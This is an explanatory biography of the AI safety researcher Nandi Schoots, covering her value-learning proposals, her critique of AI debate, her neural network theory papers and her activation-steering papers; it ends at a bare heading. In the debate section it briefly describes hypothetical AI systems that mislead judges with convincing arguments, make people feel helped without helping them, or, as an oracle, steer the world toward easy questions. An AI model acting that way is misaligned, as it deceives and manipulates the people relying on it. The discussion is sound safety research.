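# Nandi Schoots: career and research in AI safety

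## Entry into AI safety and first writings, 2017 to 2020

Nandi Schoots is a researcher in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. She studied pure mathematics at Leiden University in the Netherlands and helped organise the first AI Safety Camp in April 2018. Between 2019 and 2025 she did a doctorate at King's College London, with a thesis titled *Untangling Neural Networks*, and in 2024 she became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports work on the risks of advanced technology, lists her in its class of 2024.

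### Some basic concepts

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is hard partly because developers do not explicitly program most of what a modern system does. They build a neural network, a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs score well on some measure. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers each layer computes while the network processes an input, vary from input to input.

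Language models, which chatbots run on, are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A developer can look up every weight in a model, but billions of numbers do not explain why it gave one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this by studying which internal computations produce a neural network's behaviour. Much of Schoots's later work is in or close to this field.

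Her first writings are about a different part of alignment called value learning, which studies how an AI system could find out what people want. They use terms from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system called the agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world. If that function leaves out something people care about, the agent keeps getting better at the wrong task.

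### From mathematics to the first AI Safety Camp

Schoots came to AI safety from pure mathematics. According to the organisers' biographies in *AI Safety Research Camp*, the early 2018 proposal for the camp, she held a research master's degree in the subject from Leiden, with a minor in psychology. Her studies centred on algebraic geometry, which deals with the shapes that polynomial equations define, and she wrote her thesis in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Universiteit Leiden's *Theses*, an archive of student work, lists two theses by an "N. Schoots", both supervised by R.S. de Jong. The first is a bachelor's thesis from August 2013, *A Categorical Approach to Varieties over k*, and the second, *Generalising canonical extensions of posets to categories*, from December 2015, is presumably the master's thesis. The archive gives only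 an initial, but the surname, university and subject all fit.

By early 2018 she was working as a data scientist in the Netherlands. She also belonged to an AI safety study group and helped with the reinforcement learning part of RAISE, an online course on AI safety. She is not known to have publicly explained why she moved towards the field. In *Nandi Schoots*, a much later profile for MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, she describes the research questions she looks for but not how she entered the field.

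The idea for the camp came from Linda Linsefors, a physicist who had studied AI safety online for about a year. In November 2017 she went to a London conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. She hoped to find people to do research with, and left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to try. She set up a Facebook group and a sign-up form with Remmelt Ellen, who managed operations for the movement's Dutch organisation. Schoots found the group, joined the organisers' first call and went on to lead interviews and the programme. The core team, all volunteers in several countries, formed within a week.

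The organisers wanted to help people interested in AI safety start doing research. Few experts had time to train newcomers, so the plan was for small teams to work on narrow questions and ask experts only for occasional advice. The organisers did not try to persuade outsiders that alignment mattered, and they hired no teachers. Participants proposed their own topics within four areas: the theory of idealised rational agents, the safety of machine learning, policy and strategy, and human values.

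The organisers first planned a small trial on Gran Canaria in April 2018, in a flat for twelve, before a full camp in July. But 32 people applied, and the organisers judged most of the applications strong, so they booked an entire hostel and ran the full camp three months early. They held an interview call with every applicant, accepted 25 people, of whom 4 could not come, and formed 5 teams. The camp cost €11,572, or roughly €550 for each of the 21 who attended, excluding some items the organisers paid for themselves. Donors had given somewhat more than that, and the remainder went towards the next camp.

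The teams prepared online for about six weeks and then spent ten days together. The organisers divided the programme into three stretches, each with a workload that built up and then eased, and gave participants half a day off on the fourth day and a full day off on the seventh. They hoped this would let teams work hard without burning out. On the fifth and sixth days, participants held sessions to help one another past obstacles. A few people found these surprisingly useful, but the sessions took daylight hours away from research, so the organisers recommended optional evening sessions for future camps. They also recommended limiting teams to four people, after a team of five split in two because its topic was too small for all of them.

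Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, funded one team to continue its work on bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited computing power. Another team wrote code for a set of simple test environments for AI safety. A third was working on a paper that appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021 as *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. At least two participants shifted their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence.

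The organisers had set two targets for their main camp: at least three promising draft papers, and at least three participants with funding or a research role within a year. Linsefors and a fellow organiser reported soon afterwards that the camp had met the second target in less than a month, but that it was too early to judge the first. These are the organisers' own figures, and some participants would probably have found funding anyway, since many were already junior researchers or had already settled on the field. Most of the original organisers were too tired to lead a second edition, so former participants took over. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* covers a tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025.

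### Liking, wanting and approving

The second camp took place in Prague in October 2018, and this time Schoots was on a research team. She and two teammates worked on human preferences and published their proposal in a long forum post that November. The post starts from the idea that people are often in conflict with themselves. For example, a dieter enjoys sweets but wishes not to eat them, and an addict seeks out a drug that no longer gives any pleasure. An AI system that learns from a single source of evidence will misread such people. If it relies only on what they say, it will go wrong whenever they lie, leave something out or do not know what they want, and if it relies only on what they do, it may infer that a dieter who keeps lapsing prefers to eat as much sugar as possible.

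The team therefore separated three types of preference, drawing on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's research on reward in the brain. Liking is the pleasure a person experiences. Wanting is the motivation to pursue something, whether or not it brings pleasure. Approving is the reflective judgement that an action is right, or fits the kind of person one wishes to be. The team found an everyday example of every combination of positive and negative liking, wanting and approving. In their examples, people like, want and approve of love, but approve of work without liking or wanting it. They concluded that the three types are independent, which goes slightly further than the examples support. The examples show that whether one type is positive or negative does not determine whether another is, but the types may still be strongly correlated, and the team accepted that they influence one another.

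None of the three is directly visible, so each needs a stand-in that a machine can observe:

- For liking, the team proposed to record people's facial expressions as they act in some well-defined setting, and to convert each expression into a number.
- For wanting, they proposed inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that works backwards from a person's behaviour to the reward function that would best explain it.
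- For approving, people would simply rate each state of the setting with a number.

The result is three reward functions over the same set of states, which the team would then rescale to make them comparable. Suggested settings included a living room with a robot assistant and taxi driving, where researchers were already applying inverse reinforcement learning to drivers' data.

The three numbers still have to be combined into one. The authors looked to economics, voting theory and constitutional law for conditions that a good rule might satisfy, and set out three. A state that scores higher than another on liking, wanting and approving should also score higher overall (order preservation). Approval, or some set of basic values, should be able to block an outcome (a veto). The three scores should not differ too much (inequality aversion).

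Their own example is Bob, who is on a diet and has a sweet tooth. Suppose his scores, on a scale from −10 to 10, are those in the first three columns of numbers below. The other columns apply three of the team's rules. The first uses only the wanting score. The second penalises each score's distance from 100, using the formula −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)², where L, W and A stand for liking, wanting and approving. The third, the threshold rule, uses the lowest of the three scores if it is below −5. Otherwise, it uses the approval score if that is below 0, and the average of all three if not.

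| Bob's situation | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Wanting alone | Distance from 100 | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees sugar and eats it | 8 | 9 | −6 | **9** | **−27,981** | −6 |
| Sees sugar and abstains | −4 | −7 | 7 | −7 | −30,914 | −7 |
| Never sees sugar | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −29,025 | **1.7** |

A robot following either of the first two rules would let Bob have his sugar. One following the threshold rule would keep the sugar out of sight, and one going by approval alone would prefer that he resist temptation. So what the robot does depends on the rule, even when everyone agrees about the measurements.

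As written, the threshold rule fails the first of the three conditions, though the authors held that it meets all of them. A state with liking and wanting at −4.5 and approval at −0.5 scores −0.5. If liking and wanting rise to −4 and approval rises to 0.5, the state is better in every respect, but the rule switches to the average and the score falls to −2.5. A repaired rule might avoid this drop, but the mistake suggests that even a short list of reasonable conditions is hard to satisfy.

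Schoots and her teammates proposed choosing a rule case by case, for instance by asking people how they want their own conflicts settled, or by giving more weight to whichever type is easier to measure accurately. They also thought the framework could be useful without a good rule. When the three measures disagree, an AI system can treat the disagreement as a warning that it may have misread the person, and ask. This seems to be the strongest part of the proposal, since it avoids the difficulties with the arithmetic.

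One commenter doubted that the division into three would be very useful, because everything has to merge into a single decision in the end, and the merging function might be too complicated and depend on too many other things. Others suggested further types, such as the feeling of deserving something. The team had run no experiment that could answer these doubts, but they proposed a small questionnaire study as a sensible next step.

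### Separating the proposer from the explainer

In the 2018 post, the machine infers people's preferences by observing them. In July 2020, by then a doctoral student, Schoots published her next post on value learning, about cases in which people do not yet know what they prefer and need help finding out. It responds to *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI.

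In their scheme, two AI systems receive the same question and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements, each defending its own answer and attacking the other's, until a human judge picks a winner, which receives the reward. A judge who could not have answered the question alone may still be able to follow an argument about it. The authors hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honesty would be the winning strategy. The judges' verdicts can then serve as training data about what people value once they have heard the arguments.

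Schoots objected that debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, so training favours convincing arguments, even misleading ones. Defenders of debate rely on the opponent to expose deception, which she compared to bandaging a wound when it would be better to prevent it. She argued that a debater has two jobs that interfere with each other, proposing a solution and helping the human think about it. A system that does both has an incentive to propose the solution that is easiest to argue for.

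She suggested splitting the jobs between two systems. An "option generator" would learn from people's answers to many questions about their values and predict which solution a person would choose. It would have no contact with the person whose values it predicts, and ideally no means of influencing them. An "epistemic helper" would help the person reason and receive its reward for that help. It might act like a teacher or a therapist, or draw diagrams of the likely consequences of a choice.

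Schoots illustrated the difference with a holiday example that also appears in the 2018 paper, a choice between Alaska and Bali. The human has no passport for Bali but could get one quickly. A debater arguing for Bali will not mention the passport, because doing so would help the opponent. A helper with no stake in either destination would mention it, since a person who might go to Bali needs to know.

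Schoots acknowledged in the post that the helper's reward is the weak point. If a human rates how insightful the helper was, training favours making people feel helped over actually helping them. This is a milder form of the flaw she found in debate, because the helper has no particular answer to defend. She wrote that she had no good proposal for building such a system. This is a serious gap because the option generator learns from human answers, so on questions that people cannot yet answer well, it depends on the helper to improve those answers first.

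One way round the problem is to reward the helper for how well the human can predict events after hearing its explanations. A commenter pointed out that this creates a new incentive to influence which predictions people make and how those predictions turn out. More generally, the commenter thought that helpers and oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) are dangerous if they are agents, meaning that they choose their actions for the predicted consequences or that their training rewards those consequences. Schoots conceded that an oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to steer the world towards states in which people ask easy questions. But she argued that much depends on how powerful the system is. Making the world more predictable may be far harder for it than making a person better at prediction, so she thought that even an oracle that is an agent could be safe to use in the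 short term. She added that the post would have been better if she had specified the proposal's scope and intended use.

Another commenter asked whether the helper would be just as useful without the option generator. Schoots agreed that it would be when a good explanation lets people find solutions themselves. But she noted that people who understand a problem may still lack the creativity to solve it, and then a system has to suggest solutions. She wanted that system to be separate from the explainer, because a single system doing both would again have an incentive to convince people.

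## Doctorate at King's College London, 2019 to 2025

Schoots began her doctorate in 2019 at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, which King's College London runs with Imperial College London. Elizabeth Black directs the centre, according to King's College London's *Reimagining AI Futures*. The centre emphasises symbolic AI, in which programs work with explicit facts and rules that a person can read. Schoots's MATS profile lists her supervisors as Peter McBurney of King's and Murray Shanahan of both Imperial and the AI company DeepMind.

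The centre's list of theses has downloads for some students' work but not for *Untangling Neural Networks*, so it is unclear which of her papers the thesis contains. Most of her papers are about neural networks, not symbolic systems. She wrote two of them with Dylan Cope, whose work the centre also funded, and they later worked with Shanahan on steering language models.

### Is symbolic AI safer?

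In February 2021 Schoots presented a paper at an online workshop on AI safety. She and her co-authors, Gavin Leech and Joar Skalse, asked whether inductive logic programming, a kind of symbolic AI, is safer than deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The paper grew out of an AI safety research programme, according to STAI CDT's *Nandi Schoots’ paper on the safety properties of inductive logic programming* (2021).

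Inductive logic programming learns rules from examples. A user supplies background facts, such as who is whose parent, along with some pairs of people who are grandparent and grandchild and some who are not. The system then searches for a rule that fits, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z". The result is a short program in logic. In *Safety properties of inductive logic programming* (2021), the three authors compared the two approaches as follows:

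| Property | Inductive logic programming | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying requirements | Users can add a requirement as background knowledge, if logic can express it | Most methods only penalise violations during training |
| Robustness to changed inputs | Renaming terms makes no difference, but reversing one example can change the whole program | Small changes often do little, but deliberate attacks succeed |
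| Control over the system's assumptions | Users can restrict which programs the system considers | Developers choose the architecture but understand little of what else favours one solution |
| Verification | Often easy for a finished program | Very hard even for simple properties |
| Editing after training | Users add or remove rules | Developers have little control over what exactly changes |
| Interpretability | People can read the program | People need separate methods to explain the network |

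Inductive logic programming does better on most rows, but only where the data are already symbolic. It lagged far behind neural networks on almost every task, and nobody knows how to write human values, or even the contents of a photograph, as logical rules. The authors also expected hybrids of the two approaches to lose most of the safety advantages.

They proposed a smaller role for it, in which people would supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, the system would turn these into rules, and people would check and correct the rules before passing them to a more capable system. The rules that people most need to read would then be readable. But someone would still have to describe the examples in symbols, which is the step that already limits the method.

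### Performing outside the training conditions

Schoots's two papers with Cope are about systems that encounter something new after training. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), Cope and Schoots trained pairs of agents on a game in which a "teacher" sends symbols to tell a "student" which of three things the teacher has seen. Agents trained only with themselves developed private codes, and when paired with strangers they succeeded 39% of the time, little better than guessing. Shuffling the symbols' meanings in every training game raised this to 96%, and randomly replacing 30% of the messages raised it to 98%, because the agents had to learn how to agree on a code within each game.

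Schoots and Cope's second paper, *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2023), is about images. A model usually does worse on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from those it was trained on. Some of the features it has learned will still be useful on these inputs, and others will mislead it. Schoots and Cope looked for a way to tell these features apart without seeing the new data. They suspected that a model learns a feature well if it is present in about half the training examples, because there are then many examples both with and without it. If a rare tree appears in a single photograph, the model may learn that exact pattern of pixels and fail to recognise the tree anywhere else.

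They measured this with entropy, which is highest when an outcome is hardest to predict. If a bit equals 1 in a share p of cases, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A bit that is 1 half the time has an entropy of 1, while a bit that is 1 in 95% of cases has an entropy of about 0.29.

The experiment used two networks. The first, the encoder, received an image and converted it into a fixed number of bits. The second, the distinguisher, received those bits and a line-up of images, and had to pick out the one the encoder had received. A formula in the paper's appendix for an idealised version of this game shows why entropy matters. With a line-up of three images and a single bit, the distinguisher wins 58% of the time if the bit is 1 for half of all images, but only 38% of the time if the bit is 1 for 95% of them. Random guessing would win 33% of the time.

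Schoots and Cope trained 54 pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and kept the 51 that learned the task. The channels had 64 to 512 bits, and the line-ups had 3 to 20 images. Average accuracy ranged from 91% with 64 bits and 3 images to 48% with 512 bits and 20 images. After training, they masked the lowest-entropy bits, the highest-entropy bits or a random selection by setting them to 0.5, halfway between the two possible values. They did not retrain the networks after masking.

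They then tested the networks on five other collections. The networks lost no accuracy on two of these, CIFAR-100 and a set of product photographs, so the authors set them aside. The remaining three, in order of increasing difficulty, were photographs of plant leaves (Plant Village), microscope images of bowel tissue (Colorectal Histology) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from masking up to a quarter of the bits.

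| Bits masked | CIFAR-10 | Plant Village | Colorectal Histology | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 | +3.0 | −2.0 | +9.4 |
| Random | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | +4.2 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 | −18.5 | −7.8 | −16.6 |

Masking high-entropy bits did clear damage, as expected, since they carry the most information. The evidence that low-entropy bits do harm is weaker than the title suggests. Random masking also helped on every collection, so the test is whether masking low-entropy bits helps more. It clearly did on MNIST, hardly did on Plant Village and did worse than random masking on Colorectal Histology. The results varied greatly between networks, with a standard deviation of almost 24 points for low-entropy masking on Plant Village.

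The effect was strongest for networks trained on short line-ups. With five images, masking roughly the lowest-entropy quarter of the bits raised accuracy on MNIST by 22 points, compared with 9.5 for random masking. With 10 or 20 images, the benefit disappeared. The authors could not tell whether harder training removes the effect or whether those networks were worse overall. They also could not explain why masking a few bits improved accuracy even on CIFAR-10. They suspected that it undid overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data, but the networks did just as well on test images as on training images.

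### Rewriting deep networks as shallow ones

Other doctoral papers were about the mathematical form of the networks themselves. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs its input if that input is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay switched on, the output of the whole network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. When a unit switches on or off, the formula changes. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

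In *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, Villani and Schoots (2023) used this to rewrite a ReLU network of any depth as one with three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The new network needs weights in the extended reals, which are the real numbers together with positive and negative infinity.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₂). Its two units, which come from an example in the paper, divide the inputs into four regions. The shallow version works in three steps:

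1. The first layer checks the conditions that define the regions. For each condition, a unit outputs 0 if the input meets it, and otherwise the amount by which the input misses.
2. The second layer adds up the misses for each region. The total is 0 for the region that contains the input and positive for the others.
3. The third layer works out every region's formula and subtracts infinity times that region's total, counting infinity times 0 as 0. Only the correct formula survives.

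For the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = −1, the calculation goes like this:

| Region | Formula | Total miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₂ > 0 | x₁ + 2x₂ | 1 | −∞ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ > 0 | x₂ | 3 | −∞ |
| x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | **2** |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 2 | −∞ |

The ReLU units turn the negative infinities into zeros, so the output is 2, the same as in the original network. No finite weight could replace infinity, because an input can miss a neighbouring region's conditions by an arbitrarily small amount.

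As printed, the construction fails exactly on the boundaries. At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 0, the first and third regions both have a total miss of 0, so both formulas stay active and the network outputs 6 instead of 3. The boundaries take up no volume, so this would rarely matter in practice, but the two networks are not quite identical.

Depth still matters, although the title may also give the impression that it is unnecessary. In the example, 2 hidden units became 24, 8 in each of the three layers, and the number of units grows with the number of regions, which can be enormous in a deep network. *Every Layer Counts*, a paper from August 2026, proves that in ordinary ReLU networks with finite weights, some functions that a deeper network can represent compactly need exponentially many units in a shallower one. The two results are compatible because Villani and Schoots allowed infinite weights and set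 no limit on width.

The shallow network is useful for interpretability because every part of it has a known job. A user can look up which region an input falls in and read off the formula that applies there. Villani and Schoots used these formulas to calculate exact SHAP values, which are widely used scores for how much each feature of an input contributed to the output. Researchers usually have to estimate them. A feature's score is its weight in the formula times its distance from its average in the region. The scores explain how an input differs from others under the same formula, but not why the network applies that formula to it. The method can also show whether two networks compute the same function on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing can only compare them on particular inputs.

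The main obstacle is finding the regions. A network with 16 hidden units has 65,536 possible combinations of units switched on and off, and each extra unit doubles the number. The paper's algorithm skips many impossible combinations, but it still took around 100 seconds on networks with about 11 units in their first two layers. The paper also applies it to a 16-unit network trained on two measurements of iris flowers, where all the test flowers fell into just five regions. A language model would have far too many regions to list, and a person could not learn much from reading billions of formulas anyway. Training also cannot adjust the infinite weights, although it can adjust the formulas.

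### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A follow-up paper did the same kind of translation for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a newer design. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and each unit applies a fixed function such as ReLU. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection has its own adjustable curve, and the units only add. The design is named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and functions of one variable. Its inventors argued that it is easier to interpret because people can plot each curve, but they found it about ten times slower to train.

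*Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos, 2025) shows how to convert a Kolmogorov Arnold network whose curves consist of straight segments into a ReLU network that computes the same function, and vice versa. Schoots had moved to Oxford by then, but the STAI centre's grant supported the work.

The key step is to write a bent line as a sum of ReLU units, one for each bend. Suppose a curve starts at the origin with slope 1, steepens to slope 3 at x = 2 and goes flat at x = 4. Then it equals x + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − 3 ReLU(x − 4). At x = 5, this gives 5 + 6 − 3 = 8, the curve's height at x = 4. The paper's general proof swaps two sets of weights and overlooks negative inputs, but a small rearrangement fixes both slips.

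Converting a Kolmogorov-Arnold network with 10 units per layer and five segments per curve produces a ReLU network up to 500 units wide, though most of its weights are zero. Converting a ReLU network to a Kolmogorov-Arnold network keeps the width the same and adds only about four parameters per unit.

The authors suggested that users could train a ReLU network, which is faster, and then convert it to a more interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold network. This seems unlikely to make the network easier to understand, because the conversion only rearranges the original weights as the slopes of curves that are straight lines or have a single bend. The opposite conversion looks more useful, because it lets researchers apply the large body of theory about ReLU networks to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks.

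Schoots and colleagues also claimed that, for a given number of parameters, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks divide the inputs into more regions than ReLU networks do. But they compared only upper bounds on the number of regions, which networks may not reach. The claim also fits poorly with their own count of parameters, because if every Kolmogorov-Arnold network has an equivalent ReLU network with no more non-zero parameters, that ReLU network has the same regions. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) later determined how fast the true maximum grows for these networks.

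### What happens in wider networks

Two more papers are about width, the number of units in each layer. Theorists often study infinitely wide networks because the mathematics is simpler, but in one standard version of this approach the internal layers no longer depend on the answers in the training data, so the network learns no useful representation of its inputs. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2021) fixed this by giving the training data more weight as the width grows. It also turned the theory into a practical learning method called deep kernel machines. Schoots was the fifth of six authors.

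The other paper, *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), reports an experiment and was co-authored by both of her supervisors. The experiment tested whether networks use all the weights they have even when fewer would do, much as Parkinson's law holds that work expands to fill the time available. This matters for interpretability because a large network would be easier to study if training left most of it unused.

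The authors trained image classifiers of several designs at 0.1 to 5 times their usual width. They then set the smallest 2% of weights in each layer to zero, tested the network, and repeated this until accuracy had dropped by 5%. They called the share of weights left then the effective density. They did not retrain the network between rounds because they wanted to measure the solution it had learned, not the smallest one possible.

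If a task needs a fixed number of weights, a network's density should fall steeply as the network gets wider. The table compares this prediction with results for networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. These networks are fully connected, meaning that every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The last column gives the approximate number of weights remaining, which is the total number of weights multiplied by the observed density.

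| Width | Total weights | Predicted density | Observed density | Weights remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 100% | 70.6% | 17,000 |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 91.0% | 50.7% | 64,000 |
| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 115,000 |
| 2× | 592,400 | 19.5% | 39.0% | 231,000 |
| 5× | 1,931,000 | 6.0% | 32.2% | 622,000 |

The prediction clearly failed. The widest network used about 37 times as many weights as the narrowest for the same task, even though a solution as small as the narrowest network's would have fitted inside it. The paper describes the density as largely unaffected by size. That is accurate for residual networks, a design with shortcuts between layers, where density stayed between 53% and 55%. In the fully connected networks it fell by more than half, so a growing share of their weights was idle, but far fewer than could have been.

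Schoots and colleagues considered three possible explanations. The first was that weights that start small stay small, which would fix the density before training begins. They compared the smallest 40% of weights before and after training, and expected an overlap of 16% by chance. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, trained with the popular Adam method, the overlap reached 60%. But the 16% is a share of all weights, and an overlap measured that way could never exceed 40%. The 60% is probably a share of the smallest weights, in which case chance alone would give 40% and the excess is smaller than it looks. In the first layer of the widest fully connected networks, the overlap was only 3%, so the explanation fails there. The second explanation was that wide networks learn different functions that need more weights. Schoots and colleagues compared which images each network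 got right and found some sign of this in the fully connected networks but none in the convolutional ones. The third was that wider networks give each unit a more specialised job, but they had only indirect evidence for this, from another researcher's work.

The measurements may also overstate how many weights the networks need. A weight's size does not always reflect its importance, so removing weights in order of size does not necessarily find the smallest part of a network that works. The authors suggested repeating the experiment with a method that searches for that part directly.

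## Steering language models and supervising at LASR Labs, 2023 to 2024

From 2023 Schoots also worked on changing how trained language models behave. Developers usually do this by writing a better prompt or training the model further. Activation steering instead adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The method assumes that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and the hard part is finding those directions. If there is a "fantasy" direction, for example, moving the activations along it should make the model's text more like a fantasy story.

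### Subtracting the average

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope, Schoots and Shanahan, 2023) explains why an obvious approach to steering, averaging a model's activations over many fantasy stories, works badly, and proposes a simple fix.

The problem is that a language model's activations are centred away from zero, whatever the text is about. The authors wrote each activation as αf + b + v, where f is the direction of the target behaviour, α is its strength, b is the offset shared by all texts, and v is what is specific to the example. Averaging over many examples cancels out the v terms, leaving αf + b. The average over general text is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves the part specific to the target. The authors called this subtraction mean-centring.

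Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (10, 0) on general text, (10, 2) on fantasy stories and (10, −2) on sports stories. The raw averages for fantasy and sports point in almost the same direction, about 23 degrees apart, so steering with either would have much the same effect. Adding the fantasy average to a typical activation would give (20, 2), far from anything the model normally computes. Mean-centring gives (0, 2) for fantasy and (0, −2) for sports, which point in opposite directions. Adding the centred fantasy vector to a typical activation gives (10, 2), the fantasy average.

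The results were very similar in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. The five words closest to the raw averages were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports, and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After mean-centring, the closest words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

However, the v terms cancel only if the examples have nothing in common except the target. GPT-3.5 wrote all the stories, while the general text came from the web, so the vectors may also have captured GPT-3.5's style.

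Jorgensen and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

- **Toxic comments.** GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of 95 toxic comments. A mean-centred vector from affectionate texts reduced toxicity more than the raw average did, and more than an existing method that subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". A mean-centred vector from non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, without making the text much more cheerful.
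- **Stories.** The model continued stories of one genre while the authors steered it towards another. Words typical of the new genre became more frequent. In an example with the larger Llama 2 7B, a boy who had been kicking a football came inside to report a strange creature in the garden, which turned out to be a fairy.
- **Simple functions.** Here the vector should make the model carry out an operation, such as answering "England" with "London". In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, mean-centring raised average accuracy over six such operations from 29.2% to 45.7% at the best layer. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

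The function result is the clearest of the three because it measures correct answers, while the story test only counts words. But it compares mean-centring with the simple baseline from earlier work on function vectors, not with that work's more elaborate method. Mean-centring also didn't help at some layers. The authors expected it to help most where the shared offset is largest, but their measurements didn't support this.

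The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require examples of an opposite. Fantasy stories, for instance, have no obvious opposite, but general text is easy to collect. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the overall mean as a common heuristic when matched counterexamples are unavailable. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) cites Jorgensen and colleagues among its sources for standard ways to build steering vectors.

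### Broad skills and several behaviours at once

Most steering experiments had targeted one narrow trait. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) tested on Llama 2 7B Chat whether the technique could remove a whole skill or control several behaviours together. Teun van der Weij of Utrecht University was the main author, and Schoots was the more closely involved of his two supervisors.

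They chose programming as the broad skill. They averaged the model's activations over 5,000 samples each of ordinary text, code in many languages and Python code, then added the text vector and subtracted one of the code vectors. They measured how often the model correctly predicted the next piece of text. At layer 15, steering that cut accuracy on code by 40% also cut accuracy on text by 20%. A gentler setting reduced accuracy by 10% on code and 3% on text.

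Steering against Python alone worked about as well as steering against coding in general. The authors had expected the broader skill to be harder to remove, since "coding" may be a bundle of skills with no single direction. The results may have been similar because Python made up much of the code in Llama 2's training data, which would make the two experiments nearly the same. Meta has not published that data, so the authors could not check.

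The other experiments used questions with two possible answers, each about one of five behaviours: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. One question about short-sightedness offered a choice between an 8% chance of $100 today and a 12% chance of $200 in a month. The vectors for the first four behaviours worked when used individually, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect even then.

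Merging all five vectors into one largely failed, as only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction and the effect on opposition to immigration generally reversed. Injecting the vectors separately, each at its own layer from 11 to 15, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking changed about as much as they had under individual steering, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration changed weakly and inconsistently. General accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points at moderate steering strengths.

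This comparison is somewhat biased towards separate injection, because the authors tried 81 strengths for it, from −2 to 2, but only eight versions of the merged vector. Some of those eight differed only in strength, since the mean of five vectors is their sum divided by five. A better-tuned merged vector might have done more. Later work still supports the general idea. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found that combining vectors works when each one is injected at the layer that suits it best.

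### Later tests of steering

Both steering papers report averages on models from 2023 or earlier, and averages can hide failures on individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering usually helps on average but often has the opposite of the desired effect on individual inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for the cause using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the training examples gave similar directions, and where activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Some behaviours apparently have no single direction that represents them well, so no method of averaging the examples can produce one.

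Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three techniques on up to 36 models, including function vectors, which mean-centring had improved in GPT-J. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others, across 67 behaviours and three models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, strengthening behaviour A might strengthen B, while strengthening B weakened A. But the effects were fairly predictable.

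*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge. It compared 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on two models. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage elsewhere. Methods that train their vectors tended to balance effect against damage better than methods that only average activations, such as mean-centring. On out-of-distribution prompts, the intended effect often survived but the side effects grew. Steering still has the advantage over prompting that users can turn its strength up or down.

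### Removing abilities by removing neurons

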